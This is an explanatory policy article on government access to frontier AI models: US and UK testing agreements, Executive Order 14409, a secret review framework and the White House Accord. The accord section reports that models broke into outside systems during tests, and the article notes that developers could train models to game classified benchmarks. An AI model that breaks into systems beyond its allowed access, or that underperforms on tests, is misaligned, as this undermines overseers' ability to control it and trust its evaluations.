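# Formal Partnerships Between Governments and Frontier AI Developers

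## What a partnership between a government and an AI developer consists of

Formal partnerships between governments and frontier AI developers are standing arrangements that let public officials examine, and sometimes use, the most capable AI models, often before anyone else outside the company. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a developer is a company that trains such models. In the United States and the United Kingdom, these arrangements are mostly voluntary for developers. The European Union has had the power to compel access since August 2026. Much of the policy debate concerns the benefits and drawbacks of adding a binding structure to arrangements that companies can leave.

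### Why governments want early access

Officials want to test for national security dangers that a developer may be unable to judge. When the UK government introduced its testing institute, it argued that only governments can run such tests, because the tests require "access to very sensitive knowledge". For instance, to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know where most attempts fail, and states keep much of that knowledge secret.

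Early access also gives defenders time to make repairs. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), Anthropic withheld the first version of its model Mythos from the public out of concern that people could misuse its ability to find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. Defenders who receive such a model a few weeks before attackers do can search their own networks with it and fix the vulnerabilities they find. Governments also want advance warning of emerging capabilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute counts informing British and allied policymakers about them among its main tasks.

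Developers hold the models, the computing power and most of the expertise. The British institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies, according to Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by ABC 17 News. Governments hold classified knowledge of threats and the legal authority to compel or punish. The two sides combined their strengths in a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with American officials. A Scale executive said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that his company had the capacity to build good tests, while the government knew the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Scale does not circulate the 600 questions, because models can learn the answers to a widely distributed test.

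Four public bodies do most of this work:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by October 2026 it had the new name that heads NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
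- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the science and technology ministry, tests leading models before and after release.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, handles the classified assessment of models' hacking ability and runs a centre, described in NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, that works with industry on securing AI systems.
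- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it alone of the four can seek a fine against a developer that refuses access.

### Six choices, beginning with the trigger

Any arrangement has to settle what triggers it, what the developer hands over and when, who sees the results, what the government may do with them, and what happens if the developer refuses. If the parties leave any of these open, whichever side holds the model or the results will decide it.

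The trigger can be a planned release, a measured capability, or the developer's judgement that officials would want to know. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a capability trigger: a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the director of the NSA decides that its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The choice of trigger limits which models an arrangement can catch. For example, a model with expert knowledge of virology but modest hacking skills would not cross a cyber threshold. The AI Act has a broader trigger. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when documents alone do not show whether its developer complies with the Act.

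### What the developer hands over

Defense One pointed out that "access" for the NSA could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving the model to test the security of classified networks. For testing, the most careful vocabulary is in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes three depths of access.

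| Depth | What testers can do | What they gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with safeguards off | A view of dangerous capabilities before release, at little risk to the developer's secrets | Findings depend heavily on which questions testers think to ask |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each next word, and retrain the model on their own data | More accurate estimates, and a better chance of drawing out hidden abilities | Testers could work out the model's size and design |
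| White-box | Also inspect and alter all internal states, and retrain the model towards a goal of their own | The best chance of finding behaviour that questioning misses | Testers could reconstruct parts of the model itself |

Most outside testers get black-box access, which makes rare answers hard to find. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, since (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90. If testers can read the probability that the model assigns to each successive piece of text, they can calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear.

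Black-box testing is much more informative when testers also get a version of the model with reduced safeguards and access to the model's internal reasoning. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and place filters around them, so a tester who gets a refusal from the public version cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or the safeguards stopped it. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Internal reasoning is the intermediate steps a model writes out before answering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that these steps can reveal capabilities and risks that the final answer does not.

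Handing over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, differs from giving other kinds of access because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer. Even white-box testing does not require a transfer, because testers can work on the developer's premises or through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. But the developer can then record the testers' questions, and a well-informed question about a weapon may give away a secret. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore allows the Commission to make a developer switch off logging, and CAISI's agreements deal with the problem by allowing tests in classified settings. The regulation also lets the Commission ask for source code, weights, or every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

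A government that receives such material also becomes responsible for protecting it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

The documents a developer shares are an important part of a partnership. Charnock and colleagues list training data, the settings under which the model will run, the developer's internal test results, and its safety measures. A developer may share each in outline or in full. As an example of minimal disclosure, OpenAI once assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. With full disclosure, testers would receive the internal reports and transcripts and could look for tests that the company ran badly.

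### Timing, results and refusal

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. External testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that fail. Longer windows can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the version tested is not the one people will use. The American order allows for access of up to 30 days before the developer sends the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Because 30 days is a maximum, on a plain reading a developer could offer only three.

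An agency can keep test results to itself, return them to the developer, share them with other agencies or allies, or publish them. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, so its findings are shared fairly widely within the government. Whether the public sees them is less settled. In June 2026, US Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) discussed reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Withholding findings keeps the details of a dangerous capability from people who would exploit it, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the testers' work.

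The two sides' interests diverge most over what a government may do with a model and its test results. A developer may gladly let officials look for dangers in a model but object to their using it in an intelligence operation. Defense One, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, described the NSA experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The executive order accordingly makes access subject to limits on both use and disclosure. In Europe, test results can lead to orders. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

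A developer that refuses to cooperate in a voluntary arrangement faces no legal penalty. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. In the EU, by contrast, a developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A single arrangement can also have both voluntary and compulsory elements. Christopher Koopman, a critic of the American order, said that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the "covered frontier model" label (Breaking Defense, 2026).

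### From notification to approval

The sixth choice, the degree of obligation, has four levels. Under *voluntary notification*, a developer chooses to tell officials about a model or send it to them, and may stop doing so. An *access agreement* is a signed but usually non-binding document that sets the terms of testing in advance. An *access duty* legally requires the developer to give a government the model and penalizes refusal, but does not let the government block release. Under an *approval requirement*, the developer may not release the model until a public body, or an organization acting for one, gives permission.

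When government testers run late, a developer that only has a duty to give them access can release the model anyway. If the release requires government approval, the developer has to wait, so a shortage of government staff delays the release.

Some regimes span more than one step. The EU imposes an access duty, but the Commission also has a stronger power. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market. This is not an approval requirement, because a developer needs no permission unless the Commission intervenes. The American order uses only the two lower steps and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, though some proposals in Congress would require evaluation before release.

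Two further models of partnership are defined by who does the work, so they fall outside this scale of how firmly the law requires it. A supervised industry body, such as FINRA in US finance, is a private organisation funded by the firms it oversees and supervised by a public regulator. Developers could submit models to such a body voluntarily, or a statute could require them to. In joint work, company and government staff test models, conduct research or secure data centres together, often inside the national security system. This could also be based on goodwill, contract or law.

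### One model under two arrangements

Suppose a fictional developer, Larch, has trained a model, Heron, that turns out to be unusually good at finding flaws in the software that controls water pumps.

Under a bare notification, Larch decides for itself that Heron is worth mentioning. If it had said nothing, the government might have learned about Heron from the news. Ten days before release, Larch sends an official a four-page summary. The summary includes strong results on security tests but leaves out the flaws themselves, because the official has no obligation to keep them confidential. The official forwards it to a few colleagues. They can warn water companies to be alert, but they cannot say which pumps are at risk or check whether Larch tested Heron well.

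Now suppose that Larch has signed an access agreement covering every major new model. Four weeks before release, government testers get remote access to Heron and to a second version with reduced safeguards. They also get the model's written reasoning and Larch's internal test reports. The public version refuses to attack a replica of a pumping station, but the second version breaks in, and its reasoning shows that it used two flaws the manufacturer didn't know about. Under the agreement, Larch, the testing body and the agency that defends infrastructure may see the findings and may use them only for repairs. The manufacturer has a fix ready in the third week, and Larch tightens Heron's filters.

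Some water companies are slow to install the fix, and the testers advise Larch to wait another month. Larch is still free to release Heron on the planned date and to leave the agreement before its next model. An access duty would forbid it to leave, under threat of a fine. Only an approval requirement would allow the government to delay Heron's release until the pumps were safe.

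## The agreements, order and accord now in place

American and British officials deal with frontier developers through five main instruments, all voluntary: CAISI's testing agreements, the British memoranda of understanding, Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the unpublished framework that carries out that section, and the White House Accord of September 2026. They differ in how much the public can read. The accord does not involve giving officials a model.

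### The CAISI agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta does not appear in either announcement.

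The 2024 agreements applied to "major new models", a phrase the Congressional Research Service quotes, but neither announcement defines "major". Nothing public limits the agreements to one kind of danger, so CAISI can examine a model's knowledge of biology or chemistry as well as its hacking skill.

CAISI can test a model before its public release and again afterwards. Testing after release matters because developers often change a model and its filters once it is public, and because new tests may have been developed since the first round. Developers also do joint research with CAISI and often supply versions with reduced safeguards, which make testing more informative. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

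Results go back to the developer, which decides how to respond. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. Officials elsewhere in government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security.

NIST has announced the agreements without publishing their texts. Outsiders therefore do not know:

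- how much notice a developer must give, or how many days testers get;
- whether a developer may hold back some versions of a model;
- what agencies other than CAISI may do with a model once they have seen it;
- how either side ends the arrangement.

The Congressional Research Service similarly complained that the 2024 agreements neither provided for public transparency about testing nor included every frontier developer. The renegotiation adds to the problem because outsiders cannot compare the old terms with the new ones. NIST says the terms are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. That is a sensible aim when tests go out of date within months, but flexible terms also leave more to the goodwill of whoever is in charge at CAISI and at the company.

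### The British memoranda

The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). The memoranda are public and not legally binding. They are much broader than the American agreements, and much of their content concerns economic cooperation, such as the use of AI in public services and scientific research. Their security provisions are mainly commitments to share technical information and do research with UK AISI.

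The memoranda give limited guidance on the six choices that any access arrangement has to settle. They do not define which models a developer should submit, how many days testing should last, or what happens if a developer refuses. UK AISI settles such matters with each developer separately. The British public can therefore learn little about testing from the memoranda, even though they are published. The American agreements are not public, but a description of the testing is.

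A memorandum of this kind gives UK AISI a working relationship with a developer, but little recourse if the developer loses interest or another government objects. This became a practical concern in September 2026, with reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from the institute.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on "secure frontier model deployment", gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for early access. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. The Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, has only a consulting role.

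That division of labour is slightly odd, because four weeks earlier NIST had announced that CAISI would be the industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. A developer that signed with CAISI in May found in June that a second group of officials wanted to see its most capable models before release. The order does not settle whether one round of testing can satisfy both groups.

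**Clause (a)** requires the agencies to build a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests for comparing models, to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Before designating one, the director of the NSA must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others.

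Secrecy has a reasonable purpose. Attackers could use a published test to learn which skills the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But developers will see the assessments only "as appropriate" and may have no way to dispute them. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. The definition is instead in a document that most of the industry and most of Congress cannot read.

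**Clause (b)(i)** requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation. This partly makes up for the secrecy of the threshold, because a company can find out whether its model qualifies before it has planned a release date, bought advertising and promised the model to customers. However, the clause relies on developers to come forward, and the order does not require them to report a model they suspect would qualify.

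**Clause (b)(ii)** covers access for up to 30 days. In the White House text, this period comes before the date when developers plan to release the model "to other trusted partners". Access comes with limits on use and disclosure, and with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders.

Many accounts describe this timing differently. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 30 days as running before public release. The difference can double how long the government has a model before the public does. Suppose that Larch, the fictional developer from the previous section, plans to give its model Heron to hospitals and banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, officials could have Heron from 2 August, 60 days before the public. If the 30 days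 ran back from public release instead, officials would receive Heron on 1 September, the same day as the hospitals and banks, and would have no chance to examine it before it left the company.

The clause sets no minimum interval between release to partners and release to the public, so Larch could supply the hospitals one day and everyone else the next. It also gives no date to count from if Larch skips the partners altogether.

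Under clause (b)(iii), the developer and the government are to "collaborate" in selecting the trusted partners that get early access. The aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order, which suggests who might benefit, directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

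This clause extends the arrangement beyond testing by giving officials a part in deciding which organisations receive a valuable product first. The order provides no criteria for the choice and no way to settle a disagreement, for example if Larch wanted to include a large customer that officials distrusted, or officials wanted to add a utility that Larch thought careless. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer presumably makes the final decision, although it may not want to overrule an agency that can designate its models.

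Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only Section 3, and Section 5 of the order preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. In the same month, the administration used one of those powers, export controls, to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily.

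Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. So if officials kept Heron for too long, or leaked it, Larch could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a contract or some other law. The framework's confidentiality terms, which the order left to the agencies, therefore matter more to a cautious developer than anything in the order itself.

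Officials may also learn more than a model's test scores, since the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own adversarial testing. It also said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. A related presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, and the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities deal more with joint security work than with access to models before release.

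### The framework of August 2026

A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with a larger group of companies. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish the framework.

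Outsiders' knowledge comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings, so it is second-hand and may be incomplete. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download the weights of an open model. The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

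If that account is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. The order tests only for cyber capability, while the framework's "national security risks" could also include biological and chemical dangers. The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models. A model could therefore meet the NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability and still fall outside the framework because its developer planned to release the weights.

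The other reported terms are:

- *Security.* The models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.
- *Reviewers.* Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, and no single office would be in charge.
- *Version.* Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to the version they will release, and not early ones.
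- *Staff access.* During the review period, "employees would be limited from accessing models".

It is unclear whose employees the last item refers to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took it to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a considerable demand, since companies use unreleased models in their own work, and would touch on a risk that many governance proposals overlook. But the order requires protections against insider risk when the government receives a model, and limits on government employees would fit that requirement just as well. It seems more likely that the item refers to government employees, though the published accounts do not confirm this.

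The preference for near-final models makes officials more likely to test the version people will use, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any faults before release.

#### Why the White House did not publish it

The administration has never fully explained its decision not to publish the framework. The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not, though the order does not require its publication. A White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini considered it unclear whether the administration had national security reasons or simply did not want comments from outside experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the decision "baffling".

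There may be a good case for withholding the parts of the document that describe where the models are held and how officials guard them, since those details would help a thief. The danger in publishing the confidentiality rules, the length of the review, or the criteria for trusted partners is harder to see. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* noted that the criteria for choosing organisations with approved access remained unpublished even after a limited set of them had received models.

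Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond. The unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all. That may be the most important question about the framework for UK AISI, which depends on voluntary access to American companies' models.

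The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner wrote. There is no sign that the White House has released it since.

#### The exclusion of open models

The framework leaves open models out of the definition and reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts them once developers have released them. The White House has not publicly explained this choice. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, offered one practical reason in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He said the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and a voluntary American framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Another source told Axios that the framework works because companies want to be in the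 government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

This explains why the framework cannot cover Chinese models, but not why officials would exclude an American developer that planned to release open weights and was willing to let them review the model first. Review before release is arguably more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The developer of a closed model can tighten its filters or withdraw the model if a danger is discovered later, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

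#### The complaints of smaller developers

Nolan reported that some people in the industry thought the exclusion would help companies that are trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers might come to see government review as a mark of approval and prefer the closed models that had been through it, while developers of open models would have no way to earn the same mark. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

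Accounts differ somewhat on who took part in the preview. Forlini listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the meeting on 4 August, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cited a report by the news outlet Semafor that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the conversations. Both could be true if a few small companies attended and most did not.

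In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours enforceable federal rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. They argued that keeping the framework secret entrenches the largest developers and leaves everyone else uninformed about what it says.

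The complaint about secrecy seems stronger than the one about a mark of approval. The order does not provide for a certificate, and there is little evidence so far that customers treat a review as one. But a company two years from the frontier has to plan its security, contracts and release process around rules it has not seen, while its larger competitors have read them and three have commented on a draft. Publishing the rules would remove that disadvantage with little downside.

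### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence arose from concern over disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. In December the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI.

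The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it gives no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reported the terms.

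| Layer | What the company undertakes | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use; keep them from entering outside systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
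| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from all the teams and auditors | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

These promises are fairly definite, except for the date of the board meeting, which is only an aim, but they mostly concern setting things up. Stan observed that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also sets its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor, so a company could meet every deadline with weak standards and an undemanding auditor.

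The accord does not involve sharing models with the government. Each company hires an outside auditor to examine its controls and report to a committee of the company's board. Officials learn whether the company has appointed people and met dates, but not necessarily what its models can do. An auditor might confirm that Larch's controls are excellent without any official having seen Heron. Even if the NSA tested Heron thoroughly, it might not learn whether those controls work.

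Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, although its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

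The Super Intelligence Force gives the accord some continuity. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it in early October. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Its December meeting turned four undated commitments into a short schedule, which will make it easier to see whether a company has fallen behind, but the force has no announced power to punish one that does.

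### The instruments side by side

The American instruments do not all cover the same companies. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have agreements with CAISI and are part of the accord. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but appear in neither of CAISI's announcements. The entries for the August framework are based on press reports.

| Instrument | Developers | Trigger | What officials receive, and when | Who sees the results | Is the text public? |
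|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (August 2024, renegotiated; May 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | "Major new models" in the 2024 agreements; later wording unknown | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | CAISI, the developer and experts from other agencies | No |
| UK memoranda (2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None set | Technical information and joint research; no schedule for models | Not specified | Yes |
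| Executive Order 14409, Section 3 (June 2026) | Any that choose to take part | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | Yes, except the benchmark and threshold |
| Framework under the order (August 2026) | Companies that choose to take part; open models excluded | Closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk | Near-final models, held in high-security environments | Officials from various parts of the administration | No |
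| White House Accord (September 2026) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (later listed as SpaceX), Nvidia | Training or deploying frontier models | No models; progress on controls and audits | A committee of the company's board | Yes |

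## The case for keeping cooperation voluntary

People who want cooperation to stay voluntary mostly accept that officials should see frontier models early but object to forcing developers to take part. The Trump administration holds this view, as does David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and has kept much of his influence since. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Some civil liberties advocates distrust compulsion for a different reason. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, approved of the order's attempt to avoid mandatory licensing but warned against using the order to punish companies for political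 reasons.

Supporters of voluntary cooperation argue that its terms can change as fast as the models do, and that companies share more when officials cannot use what they learn to punish them. They also argue that a mandate would slow American companies in their competition with Chinese ones, and that officials lack the skill to write fixed rules.

### The draft order of May 2026

Most of these arguments came up in the dispute over Executive Order 14409. Trump planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying that he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken since the previous evening with Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and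 Wendler, 2026) reports that Sacks told him companies were already cooperating, and that federal review before release would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. Sacks also feared that a voluntary review might become mandatory. Another reason for the cancellation was that several chief executives could not attend at such short notice.

The draft order, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, called for a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give officials access for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners. It also contained the same clause against mandatory licensing as the signed order. Some news reports nevertheless described the draft as mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described a mandatory 90-day review, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump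 Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that the draft would have required companies to provide access. The confusion may come from the negotiations, because Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that some people had pushed for a mandatory version.

The administration revived the order within two weeks. WIRED credits the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who worked with the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not put off a framework forever. Industry officials had asked for a 14-day window instead of 90 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found only one other notable change, which adds the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

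Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). His other fear applies to the signed order as much as to the draft, because a later president could replace the order, including its clause against licensing, with a stricter one. Anyone who shares that fear has a reason to want Congress to set limits in law. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, an essay broadly in favour of the order, recommends that Congress do so.

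### Terms that can change with the models

New models can make a test useless within months, and Congress rarely acts that quickly. In September 2026, Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass. The executive branch cut the window from 90 days to 30 in less than two weeks, and CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic without legislation. A statute that named particular tests, or defined a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, could easily be out of date by the time it took effect.

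Terms that officials can change quickly are also hard to rely on. A few phone calls helped to stop the order in May. Senator Josh Hawley, who has proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department, told reporters he was glad the administration was doing some of this informally, but he wanted to firm it up "so we know that it's going to be done going forward".

Developers also have grounds for complaint. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst quoted in the essay on the signed order, pointed out that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving their views on trusted partners. Sacks says the order is meant only for models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not for routine updates. The order's text contains no such limit, so a developer could rely on his interpretation and then find that another official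 reads the order differently.

A legislature can also set the duty in law and leave the details to an agency. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to give access, and the Commission set out the procedure in a separate regulation. The need for flexibility is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute.

### Candour

Much of what testers want is risky for a developer to share, such as a version of the model without safeguards or the results of internal tests that went badly. If this material can lead to a fine or a ban, the company's lawyers will probably advise it to supply only what the law requires. A developer that expects help fixing problems has more reason to mention one that testers would have missed. The order's limits on use and disclosure are meant to encourage such disclosures, and aviation regulators have offered similar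 protections to people who report their own errors.

But voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that protection. Officials who learn of a dangerous capability through a voluntary test could still restrict the model under export controls, and the developer could not sue under the order. In a statement reported by CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner said he was worried that the administration might use the partnerships to press companies into changing their products or terms of service for partisan ends.

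A statute could compel access and still protect developers better than the order does, by barring agencies from using the results in a prosecution or a contract dispute. The argument that voluntary cooperation encourages candour is strongest against a regime like the EU's, where the office that tests a model can also seek a fine. Even there, goodwill is an uncertain substitute for a legal requirement, because a company that discovers something alarming just before a valuable release has a strong motive to share less.

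### The lead over China

Trump gave competition with China as his reason for withdrawing the draft. The argument is that American developers would have to wait for review while Chinese developers faced no equivalent requirement, and each day of waiting would give competitors time to catch up.

How much this matters depends on the size of closed models' lead over open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the scores of publicly available models on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The lead is longer in hacking ability, the capability that triggers the order. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates it at six to seven months.

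A 30-day wait would use up about 32 per cent of a 93-day lead (30/93).

| Wait before release | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a 64-day lead | Share of a 6–7 month lead in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (industry's request) | 15% | 22% | 7–8% |
| 21 days | 23% | 33% | 10–11% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 32% | 47% | 14–16% |
| 45 days | 48% | 70% | 21–25% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 97% | 141% | 42–49% |

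If each day of government access delayed release by a day, a 90-day window would have used up nearly the whole general lead. That would make the industry's resistance to the draft easy to understand.

However, access need not delay release, because officials can examine a model while its developer runs its own pre-release tests. Suppose that Larch, the fictional developer from earlier sections, finishes training its model Heron on 1 September and needs until 6 October for its own tests and repairs. If officials receive Heron on 6 September, they have 30 days to examine it and the release date does not change. If Larch sends them the model only after finishing its own tests, release moves to 5 November. Sacks accepted this when he said that developers could comply with a 30-day window without delay.

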